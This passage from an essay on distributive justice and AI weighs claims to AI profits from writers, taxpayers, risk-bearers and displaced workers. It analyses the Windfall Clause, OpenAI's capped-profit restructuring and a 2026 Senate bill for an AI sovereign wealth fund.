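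Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, objects that if fairness only means satisfying owed shares proportionally, it cannot help us decide who should have them or judge how they arise. Suppose a law gives websites the rights to everything people post on them. If owed shares follow those rights, the websites should get the money, and the writers cannot use Broome's formula to show that the law is unfair.

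The formula also can't guide us in distributing goods that nobody owes to anyone. Tomlin discusses a divorced father who leaves his younger daughter out of a trip to the zoo. The father leaves out the neighbour's daughter too, but only his own daughter seems to have a grievance. Similarly, a government might have no duty to pay a dividend, but it would be unfair to pay one only to men.

We could fill the gap by saying that everyone is owed an equal share of whatever is good. According to Tomlin, Broome considered this idea but was highly sceptical of it. Without it, we have to examine each proposed ground for a share separately.

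### Four grounds compared

Suppose an AI company has $120 to divide between an Owner, a Worker and a Poor person. The Worker has written five times as much online as the Owner, and the Poor person has written nothing. For every $8 the Owner paid towards public research, the Worker paid $3 and the Poor person $1. All three face the same risk from AI. The Worker has lost twice as much pay to AI as the Poor person, and the Owner has lost none. The table shows what each person receives if the company divides the money in proportion to only one of these: online writing, research funding, risk or lost pay.

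| Ground | Owner | Worker | Poor person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing supplied | $20 | $100 | $0 |
| Taxes paid for research | $80 | $30 | $10 |
| Risk borne | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Pay lost | $0 | $80 | $40 |

The case for paying writers starts with how much text AI companies have taken for free. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares the text used to train AI models to the common land of preindustrial England, where villagers grazed animals and gathered firewood until wealthy landowners made most of it their private property. Millions of people wrote the text, and Williams argues that AI companies are now turning it into private wealth. The companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, but Williams expects the people who wrote the text to receive in the low billions, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

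Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the text used to train large language models from scratch. They deliberately keep the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150, an academic paper $11 and a blog post $4. Even so, the text for each of the 64 models they studied would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. For several recent models, it would have cost more than $10 billion.

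This is a creditor's measure, because it gives the cost of replacing the text and does not depend on profits. Dividing $10 billion among a billion people who have written something online gives $10 each.

The writers would have to be partners to get a share that grows with profits. Williams thinks they are the source of most of a model's value. But a model needs chips and engineers as well as text, and if we credit each input with everything that would disappear without it, we credit each with the whole model. Under the same test, a single writer gets almost no credit, since the model would be practically the same without her posts. It may therefore make more sense to say that companies owe something to writers as a group. Wintein and Heilmann allow for owed shares of this kind, with each member's part depending on what the others contributed.

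How to divide the group's money is a further question. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated payments based on how much each piece of data changed a model's errors. The results depended heavily on the method used to convert these measurements into money. With one method and one piece of data per person, most people received about the same. In other simulations, the Gini coefficient reached about 0.8, twice that of US incomes, and in one dataset the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. A flat payment to every contributor avoids this inequality, but it doesn't reward people for how much they contributed, and it still leaves out anyone who contributed nothing.

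Most real payments fit neither kind of scheme. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) identifies 73 publicly disclosed deals for training data, only six of which mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. Reddit earned $203 million from data licences and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. If the volunteers' claims are as strong as Reddit's, this is unfair by Broome's standard, although an AI company that paid neither Reddit nor the volunteers would have met that standard.

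Paying the volunteers individually would be difficult because most webpages do not record their authors in a machine-readable form, as Kandpal and Raffel point out. A tax could raise money for them as a group, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxing profits may do little to change how companies use data. It suggests that exemptions for companies that compensate creators would influence data use more directly.

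AI companies can also reply that human writers learn from thousands of books without giving the authors a share of their royalties. The writers' best answer is that no human reader can copy as much as a model does or compete with as many authors at once. But this answer relies partly on models harming writers' incomes, so it would not help someone who posts for fun and loses no income.

### Taxpayers, bystanders and displaced workers

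AI models learn partly from publicly funded research. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) points out that patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and argues that AI should be open to everyone, much as public libraries are. Equal access would benefit everyone who can use AI, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

If taxpayers want money instead, they face the problem in the table, which is that a return based on what each person paid gives the most to the largest taxpayers. To justify equal shares, we need the premise that citizens own public research jointly, whatever each of them paid. Governments also publish research partly so that companies will use it. Unless a grant came with conditions, a company that uses the results can argue that it owes nothing beyond its ordinary taxes.

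Risk is a better basis for equal shares. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If building superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, she bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They extend this claim to at least every human alive during the dangerous transition. Compensating people only after harm occurs would not work, because the victims might be dead or the company unable to pay.

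A catastrophe that killed everyone would threaten each person with the same probability, but a child would lose more years of life than her grandmother. The rich would probably ask for more money than the poor to accept the risk. Equal payments therefore require a further decision to value each life equally, regardless of the person's age or wealth.

The amount would also depend on the size of the risk, not on the company's profits. If the company reduced the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its debt on this ground would fall to about a hundredth. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging companies for the risks they create, without also counting the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful innovation. The girl could also object that compensation is no substitute for consent, and ask the company not to take the risk at all.

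A claim based on lost work supports shares that depend on how much each person lost, rather than equal shares or shares based on the gains. If a government replaced lost pay, a lawyer who had earned $150,000 would get three times as much as a clerk who had earned $50,000. Someone who never had a job would get nothing, and so would a young person who now can't find her first one. The Workers in Unshared AI have lost nothing, so they have no claim to the Owners' gain on this ground.

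Displaced workers must also explain why AI differs from ordinary competition. A baker who loses customers to a better baker usually has no right to compensation from that competitor. The workers might point out that AI could reduce demand for whole categories of skill at once, leaving them little chance to move to similar work. That is a strong reason for a society to insure its members against such losses, but it does not show that the company whose software replaced a worker owes her compensation.

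### The case from ownership

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that there is no total of wealth for anyone to divide, and that people's right to what they own depends on how they got it. They may acquire what nobody owns or receive things from others by gift or exchange. If every step was just, so is the result, however unequal. In his example, Wilt Chamberlain becomes rich because fans choose to pay to watch him play. People who buy an AI subscription similarly choose to pay its owners. On this view, a poor person has no right to any of that money just because it would make her better off. Nozick also compares taxing people's earnings to forced labour.

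But because Nozick cares about history, some of the four grounds still hold in his theory. He includes a principle for correcting past injustice, so a company that took text it had no right to use may owe the writers compensation. He also devotes a chapter to when people may impose risks on others and what compensation they then owe. His theory gives displaced workers less support. He says that people must not make others worse off by taking unowned things, but he does not count the losses a seller suffers from a new competitor.

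In a 1975 review of the book, Thomas Nagel objected that Nozick assumed very strong rights without giving them a foundation. The main disagreement is about where such rights come from. If people have them before there is any government, a tax on AI profits takes what belongs to someone else. But if legislatures partly create property rights, the Owners may have a right only to what is left after a just tax.

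### Is it a windfall?

A *windfall* was originally fruit blown down by the wind, so the word suggests that the person who receives it did nothing to get it. But AI founders and researchers worked for their profits, and investors risked their money.

Suppose 100 investors each put $1 billion into a different AI company. One company succeeds and pays its investor $150 billion, while the other 99 fail. Before anyone knew which company would succeed, each investor had one chance in 100 of winning and could expect $1.5 billion on average, even though the winner's return looks like extraordinary luck. If a government took half of any payout above $10 billion, the winner would keep $80 billion and the average would fall to $0.8 billion, so investors who foresaw the tax would expect to lose money.

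If the prize is instead $3 trillion, the winner would keep about $1.5 trillion after the same tax, and each investor could still expect about 15 times what she put in. So "windfall" best describes the profit beyond what it took to persuade people to do the work and take the risk. A high profit alone does not show how large the windfall is, because we also have to count the investments that failed.

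An investor who says she earned her profit by bearing risk also strengthens the case for the girl in Azerbaijan. The girl bears risk too, but unlike the investor, she did not choose it and could lose her life rather than only money.

### Why desert cannot strengthen a claim

A founder may say she deserves her fortune, and others may say some people deserve to be poor. Adler's definition of a distribution allows recklessness to weaken a claim, but he also argues that rankings become inconsistent if claims depend on desert. In his 2016 draft, he traces this inconsistency to a conflict with the Pareto principles and counts prudence as one possible kind of desert.

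In his example, we multiply the square root of each person's well-being by a number representing how deserving she is, then add the results.

| Option | Sofia: well-being, desert | Gabriel: well-being, desert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *x* | 100, 2 | 25, 3 | 35 |
| *y* | 100, 3 | 25, 2 | 40 |
| *z* | 98, 3 | 24, 2 | 39.5 |

Sofia and Gabriel are each as well off in *y* as in *x*, so neither has a claim to either option. The total still rises, because the better-off person is now the more deserving one. Both are worse off in *z* than in *x*, so the strong Pareto principle ranks *x* above *z*, even though *z* has the higher total.

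A different formula would not solve the problem. Adler's general argument runs as follows, with numbers added here:

1. Jim is at 20, and Sally, who is more deserving, is at 10. If desert strengthens claims, it would be more just for them to swap levels.
2. By continuity, it would still be more just if the swap cost each of them a tiny amount, leaving Sally at 19.9 and Jim at 9.9.
3. It makes no difference who has which combination of well-being and desert. An option in which Jim is the more deserving one, at 19.9, and Sally is less deserving, at 9.9, is therefore equally just.
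4. So this last option is more just than the first, although Jim has fallen from 20 to 19.9 and Sally from 10 to 9.9.

The conflict arises only if a person's desert can differ between options, as Jim's and Sally's does in the third step. If each person's desert stays the same whatever we choose, it can affect the strength of their claims without violating the Pareto principles. But AI policies would affect how people behave, and so could change what they deserve. A dividend might lead one person to waste her money and give another the security to train for a new job.

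Adler keeps the Pareto principles and gives up desert as a source of stronger claims. If we abandon continuity instead, desert can do little more than break ties. Adler suggests that we might account for responsibility by comparing people's opportunities for well-being. Broome's theory leaves more room for desert because it does not imply the Pareto principles. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, defends Broome's proportional rule and argues that it is compatible with understanding fairness as a comparison of what people deserve.

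### Whose claims count?

Adler assumes a fixed and finite population but does not say who belongs to it. Suppose the society in the running example can either share all its gains at home or share some of them with a Foreigner who is at 5.

| Policy | Owner | Worker | Poor person | Foreigner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharing at home | 85 | 22 | 18 | 5 |
| Sharing abroad | 85 | 16 | 15 | 14 |

If we count only citizens, sharing abroad is less just by the strong Pareto principle, because the Worker loses 6, the Poor person loses 3, and nobody gains. If we also count the Foreigner, the same change consists of two Pigou-Dalton transfers, so it is more just. If we measure each person's complaint against everyone better off, sharing abroad raises the total from 134 to 140 among citizens but lowers it from 244 to 214 among all four people. Neither theory determines which total to use.

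Nagel's idea of urgency underlies the theory of claims, but in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) he limits demands for economic equality to people who share a state. Nagel thinks a state must justify arbitrary inequalities to its citizens because it forces them to obey laws made in their name and expects them to accept those laws as partly their own. Trading with each other, or having governments in the same international organisations, is not enough to put people in different countries in this relationship. In his view, we must respect foreigners' basic rights and help those in desperate need, but have no duty of justice to make them our economic equals. If level 5 means severe hunger, the Foreigner can ask for food, but once he has escaped desperate need, he cannot object that citizens still have more.

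Cosmopolitans think that justice applies to everyone on Earth. Some argue that people's interests matter equally wherever they live. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), argues instead that countries depend on one another so much economically that Rawls's difference principle should apply worldwide. Beitz's argument fits AI companies well, because they sell to people around the world and train their models on what those people write.

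Other critics attack Nagel's account of the state. A. J. Julius's *Nagel's Atlas* (2006) objects that a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by no longer claiming to rule in his subjects' name. Arash Abizadeh argues in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) that border controls coerce foreigners too. Nagel's answer is that a state does not impose its immigration laws in foreigners' name or ask them to uphold those laws. The dispute is partly about whether coercion alone creates demands of justice, or only coercion by a government that claims to act in the name of those it coerces.

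In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that international institutions can owe people more than humanitarian aid even if they do not owe them equality. For instance, they can owe people proper consideration of their interests when making rules.

Whichever side is right, some people are owed a share across borders. If an AI company owes writers for their work, it owes a blogger in Kenya as much as one in California who contributed equally. If it owes people compensation for risk, it owes the girl in Azerbaijan too. Nagel's argument does not exclude these debts, because they depend on what the company has done to people or taken from them, not on a shared government. By contrast, citizens' joint ownership of research their government funded supports a share for that country's citizens.

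Proposals for sharing AI gains differ in the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would work through one country's law, while the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit people worldwide.

Great wealth could also make Nagel's humanitarian duty more demanding in practice. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its national income could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. They argue that the most important thing would then be for the state to give something rather than nothing. A cosmopolitan would still ask the state's citizens to justify keeping the other 99.9 percent.

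## The Windfall Clause: a promise made before anyone knows who will win

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits in any year in which they are extraordinarily large. The company would sign before anyone knew which company, if any, would earn such profits. A company that thinks a windfall unlikely would expect the promise to cost it very little, whereas one about to become enormously rich would have little reason to make it. OpenAI helped fund the work.

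*The Windfall Clause* (2019), an earlier conference paper, defines a windfall by its cause, as profit that a company could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The 2020 version defines it by size, as annual profit of roughly 1 percent or more of the world's economic output. Size is easier to check because nobody has to prove where the profit came from.

### What a company would owe

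The payments work like income tax bands, with each rate applying only to the part of the profit that falls within its band.

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of that part given away |
|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O’Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration, and they expect a final version to look different. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when forecasts put world output at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

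1. nothing on the first $268 billion
2. 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
3. 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 percent of the profit. Crossing a threshold never leaves the company with less money, so it has no reason to hold its profits just below one. The small payments in the second band also have a legal purpose, since a company that had made them for years would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

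In 2018, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached the second band. Several technology companies have reached it since, but none has annual profits close to 1 percent of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion.

### Who would receive the money

The proposal leaves this open, but O’Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities:

- A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would have expert managers who gave grants to whatever improved human welfare most per dollar.
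- A *Windfall Trust* would have every living person, or every adult, as an equal beneficiary.
- An *AI for Good Fund* would pay teams to use AI in pursuit of agreed international goals, such as ending hunger.

If the Trust divided $488 billion equally among 10 billion people, each would get about $49 a year. If the money went only to the poorest billion, each would get $488. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that cash alone would do the most good, and cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that preventing malaria is more cost-effective than giving people cash. But grants give a few managers great power over other people's lives. As safeguards, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest recruiting managers from several countries, barring them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries, and giving outsiders a contractual right to sue them.

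### What the promise costs before and after

We can judge an arrangement *ex ante*, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how people end up. The cost of signing looks very different depending on which we use.

Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the value of future payments by 10 percent for each year of delay and put the expected cost of the whole promise at $649 million. (The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.) The largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in that year alone. Once the company has won and its first payment is a year away, keeping the promise would cost it about $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate.

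The legal case for the Clause depends on judging it ex ante, when the company makes the promise. Directors must act in the company's interests, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow charitable gifts if they are reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, they look at the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which was 10 percent of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. A very large windfall would push the payments, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, well above that limit.

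O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the directors' decision by its expected cost at the time. They compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He gained more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. Paying him that much would have been absurd for a company of Facebook's size in 2005, but the grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it. Shareholders would also have only about three years after the company signed the Clause to challenge it, so a lawsuit would probably come too late if they waited for the windfall.

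This argument is weakest when a company already expects a windfall, which is also when the promise matters most. Its directors could not then tell a court that they expected to pay little. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, so they regard the project as urgent.

### When rivals would sign

A company needs some benefit from making the promise, even if the expected cost is low. O'Keefe and colleagues mention goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize the company's assets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds that rivals who have agreed to share the windfall have less reason to cut corners on safety, a benefit that doesn't depend on reputation.

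The analysis builds on an existing model of a race to develop transformative AI. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a company, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how close a rival's victory comes to being as bad as a disaster.

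If the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead or strong enmity therefore makes a disaster more likely. The Clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity.

For example, let *e* be 0.5 and the lead 0.2, and suppose that companies value donated money at 60 percent of money they keep. The model then gives these results:

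| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the other company |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both companies gain from every pledge in the table. The leader does best by pledging 71 percent, the smallest share that makes the race completely safe. If it had already pledged everything, it would want to renegotiate, but it would still prefer the full pledge to no pledge. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon the Clause once they learned who was ahead.

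That conclusion is too optimistic, even within their model. In their main example, *e* is again 0.5 and two companies draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 2. Before the draw, each expects about 0.58 without a Clause and about 0.60 if both pledge everything, so both have a reason to sign. But after the draw, the leader would be better off with no Clause if its lead is greater than 0.3, which happens 72 percent of the time. With a lead of at least 0.5, it would be completely safe without a Clause and could keep the whole prize, worth 1 to it instead of 0.60. With a lead between 0.3 and 0.5, it would still accept some pledge, but a weaker one than it had signed.

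The model also covers only the race. A winner whose AI has turned out to be safe has already received the benefit it signed the clause to get, and every later payment is a cost.

The case for signing early holds up better, and it becomes stronger as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, each can expect only about 0.33 without a Clause, so they would sign even if they thought donating the prize was worse than letting a rival keep it. Bova and colleagues assume that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This condition prevents rivals from undercutting signatories, but it also lets a single company block the arrangement.

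### Does a fair chance answer the loser's objection?

Suppose 100 founders have equal chances and one wins almost everything. The winner can tell the others that they had the same chance she did. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, discuss how well this reply answers the losers' complaint, citing Temkin's comparison of two equally unequal societies. In one, people's place is determined by the family they are born into. In the other, a lottery at birth gives every baby the same chance of each position. Temkin thinks the lottery society is less unfair but still substantially unfair. On this view, an equal chance weakens the losers' complaint without removing it.

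Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggest that a chance matters because it is worth something to the person who receives it. Once she has lost, the chance does nothing for her well-being, but she still had it. The philosopher David Wasserman thinks equal chances matter only because they ensure and show that nobody was favoured.

A medical example shows how these views differ. Albert and Bob will both go blind unless a doctor treats them. The first treatment would leave Albert at 1 and Bob at 0.65. The second would leave one of them at 0.95 and the other at 0.6, with each equally likely to get the better result. If everyone knows the doctor is unbiased, Wasserman's view gives her no reason to choose the second treatment. Temkin's view gives her some reason, although the better results of the first may outweigh it.

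Most people never had a chance of winning the AI race, so even a perfectly fair contest between founders would not answer their complaint about inequality. A bookkeeper could lose her job to AI but had no prospect of owning the company that built it. The Clause would at least give her a share of any windfall.

### Risks within one life and between lives

Having a stake matters because we can sometimes justify a risk to a person by pointing to what she herself might have gained. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) use this idea to argue against prioritarianism in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*.

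In Otsuka and Voorhoeve's main case, a person will soon develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could at least sit up and use a wheelchair with help. The other would cure the slight impairment. Each treatment works only against its own condition, and she is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger deciding only for her could reasonably be indifferent too.

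They then imagine a group in which half the people will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. Here they think the stranger should treat the very severe impairment, because curing someone else would not compensate the people who have it.

Prioritarians recommend treating the very severe impairment in both cases. For example, suppose one treatment would raise a person's well-being from 20 to 30 and the other from 80 to 90. If we score well-being by its square root, the first improvement counts for 1.01 and the second for 0.54, whether the two improvements are possible futures for one person or go to two different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this ignores the difference between one person and several.

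Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey show that the same problem affects any view that looks only at final levels of well-being. In another example, Albert and Bob both have impaired vision and a well-being level of 0.8. A doctor can keep them at that level or do nothing and leave the results to chance.

| Case | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Albert faces both the gain and the loss | Albert 1, Bob 0.8 | Albert 0.6, Bob 0.8 |
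| Bob may gain and Albert may lose | Albert 0.8, Bob 1 | Albert 0.6, Bob 0.8 |

Each outcome contains the same two levels in both cases, so a utilitarian, prioritarian or egalitarian who looks only at those levels must treat the cases alike. But if Albert ends up at 0.6 in the first case, the doctor can say that she took the risk for his sake, whereas in the second case she took it for Bob's. Egalitarians can explain the difference if they also care about unequal chances, since Albert is certain to end up worse off than Bob in the second case.

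If AI companies share nothing, a bookkeeper who may lose her job is like Albert in the second case. A Clause that paid her when a company earned a windfall would bring her closer to his position in the first case. The payment would need to be far more than $49 to make much difference.

Parfit defends prioritarianism in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012). In one of his cases, either Tom or Ted is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and we do not know which. We can raise the badly-off one to 20 or the well-off one to 91. Raising the well-off one gives each man a slightly higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50, but Otsuka agrees that we should help the badly-off one. Parfit then removes Ted from the case, so that Tom alone is equally likely to be at 10 or 80. Nothing has changed from Tom's point of view. Parfit asks why, if Tom turns out to be at 10, his claim to our help should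 be justified only if Ted was also involved.

A note in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* suggests an answer. Otsuka thinks we may rely on people's prospects when we know nothing else, but that we should look for further facts when we can. With Tom and Ted, we already know that one is badly off, and finding out which would only tell us whom to help. With Tom alone, finding out more might show that he is well off and should get the larger benefit.

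Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, doubts that most people share the intuition about the single patient. It seems natural to him to protect her from the worst outcome, even if she is indifferent. He also denies that justifying a risk to someone in terms of her own interests settles what justice requires. Suppose Emma has killed someone and deserves ten years in prison. We could offer her a gamble between fifteen years and immediate freedom, and say the chance of freedom was for her own benefit. People who believe in deserved punishment would still think she should serve ten years. Porter argues that prioritarians can likewise reject the patient's gamble if they think distributive justice is about protecting people from bad outcomes. He accepts the awkward consequence that it can then be unjust to give someone the treatment with the best prospects for her.

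The dispute matters less to the Windfall Clause than it might seem. Suppose three people would each be at 15 without AI, and AI would put one of them at 100, one at 15 and one at 10, with equal chances for each. Each person's expected level rises from 15 to 41.7, but we know in advance that someone will end up at 10. Parfit and Porter give extra weight to that person's level, whatever her chances of doing better were. Otsuka and Voorhoeve do not think her earlier prospects settle the matter either, because her interests compete with the winner's. All four would still let her complain about a promise that left her far behind, even if it improved everyone's prospects.

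Otsuka and Voorhoeve disagree with prioritarians when everyone gains or loses together. Suppose a cautious AI policy would give everyone a well-being of 50, while a risky one would give everyone either 20 or 81, with equal chances. The risky policy has the higher average, 50.5, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve could justify it to each person as being in her own interests. A prioritarian who values each person's outcome at the square root of her well-being would choose the cautious policy, because it scores 7.1 per person and the risky one has an expected score of 6.7.

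### How far the Clause would go

Suppose a Clause makes the Owners in the running example give up 8 units, a tenth of their 80-unit gain. The $5 trillion company would pay about the same share of its profit. The table compares two ways of using those 8 units against both Unshared AI and Shared AI.

| Distribution | Owners | Workers | Poor | Complaints against the best-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
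| Unshared AI | 100 | 15 | 10 | 175 |
| Clause with equal payments to all | 94.7 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 159 |
| Clause with payments to the Poor | 92 | 15 | 18 | 151 |
| Shared AI | 85 | 22 | 18 | 130 |

Either version of the clause reduces complaints, but they remain about ten times as great as the 15 in No AI. The clause will not satisfy someone who objects mainly to the gap between the Owners and everyone else.

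Claims support the Clause more clearly. Both versions move well-being from better-off people to worse-off people without losing any, so by Adler's argument both are more just than Unshared AI. By the same argument, Shared AI is more just than either version.

How good the Clause looks also depends on the baseline. Compared with No AI, nobody loses under either version. Compared with Equal without AI, where everyone is at 15, payments to the Poor leave nobody worse off, but equal payments leave each Poor person 2.3 worse off. Both versions fall well short of Heavily shared AI. Even if all the money goes to the Poor, they have 7 less than under that baseline, and the Workers have 15 less.

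We can also compare the Clause with what governments would have done if no company had signed. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to make governments less likely to tax a company heavily or seize its assets, and they present this as a reason to sign. But if a Clause that paid only the Poor replaced a tax that would have led to Shared AI, each Worker would lose 7 units. O'Keefe and colleagues don't intend the Clause to replace taxation, and they suggest letting a fair global tax supersede it. One advantage of the Clause over a national tax is that its money could reach people in countries with no AI companies to tax.

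### Thresholds, enforcement and discretion

The high thresholds keep the cost of the promise low, but they also make payments depend on each company's profits rather than on the total gains from AI. Suppose ten companies each make a profit equal to 0.9 percent of world output in the 2060 example. Together they would make about $24 trillion and owe $214 billion. A single company with the same total profit would owe $4.3 trillion, twenty times as much. It makes no difference to a person who has lost her job whether the gains went to one company or ten. A company could also owe little because it had spent most of its revenue on more computing power.

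Companies would have strong reasons to look for ways out of the commitment. A contract could cover subsidiaries, so that moving profits between them wouldn't help. Selling the valuable AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit. It is harder to stop key employees from leaving to start a company that has made no such promise, or to stop investors from preferring such companies. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could still attract investors by issuing new shares with first rights to any windfall.

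The greatest danger is that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might outspend the other side in court, or bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the recipients part-ownership of the company, and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law will survive. The Clause also leaves control of AI with the company, so it does little for someone whose main objection is to the Owners' power.

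Finally, under the Clause, the money is treated as a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies influence how it is spent, to make signing more attractive. That may be reasonable for a donor, but a person who is owed a share should not have to depend on the debtor's preferences. For example, a company that owes a writer for her work does not pay that debt by funding malaria prevention.

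One of their own historical examples shows that a voluntary offer to share profits does not guarantee that they will be shared. Union Minière, a company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

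### What has become of company promises

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest thing to one was OpenAI's limit on its investors' profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. These caps depended on how much each investor had received, whereas the Clause depends on a company's profits as a share of world output.

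OpenAI gave up its caps on investors' profits in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the caps made sense when it seemed one AI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful ones. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and did not block the change, and the people who might have benefited from the caps had no vote on it.

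Whether the public lost depends on how much the company eventually earns. In a simplified case, investors put in $10 billion and their returns are capped at 100 times that, or $1 trillion. If the company pays out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap but $130 billion from a 26 percent stake. If it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. OpenAI therefore gave the nonprofit more if the company is ordinarily successful and less in the extreme case the caps were designed for. It made this change after its prospects had improved enormously, and promises of this kind become expensive to keep when that happens.

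The Windfall Trust is today a nonprofit that studies and promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI. Unlike the worldwide fund that O'Keefe and colleagues imagined, it has no windfall profits to distribute and does not pay an income to the world's population.

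## Public stakes, dividends and taxes on AI

The Windfall Clause works only if companies volunteer, but a government could pass a law instead. In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed several ways for the public to share in AI profits, from a one-time tax on shares to a basic income that would begin only if many people lost their jobs.

### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock, in shares, which a government-owned investment fund would hold. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, initially $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person in America.

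According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual sales from data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Companies that reached that threshold later would pay the tax then. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so that the public owned part of only the AI business. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the commissioners could use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would harm Americans.

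Both of the bill's headline figures are uncertain. If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, all of it is worth $14 trillion. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* values Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion combined, so the $14 trillion must include many other companies, such as chip-makers.

The $1,000 payment is even less certain, because the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If companies paid the same dividend on every share, they would also have to pay private shareholders $350 billion to pay the fund $350 billion. If dividends were only 1 percent of share prices, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about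 $200 per American.

Roll Call wrote that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it.

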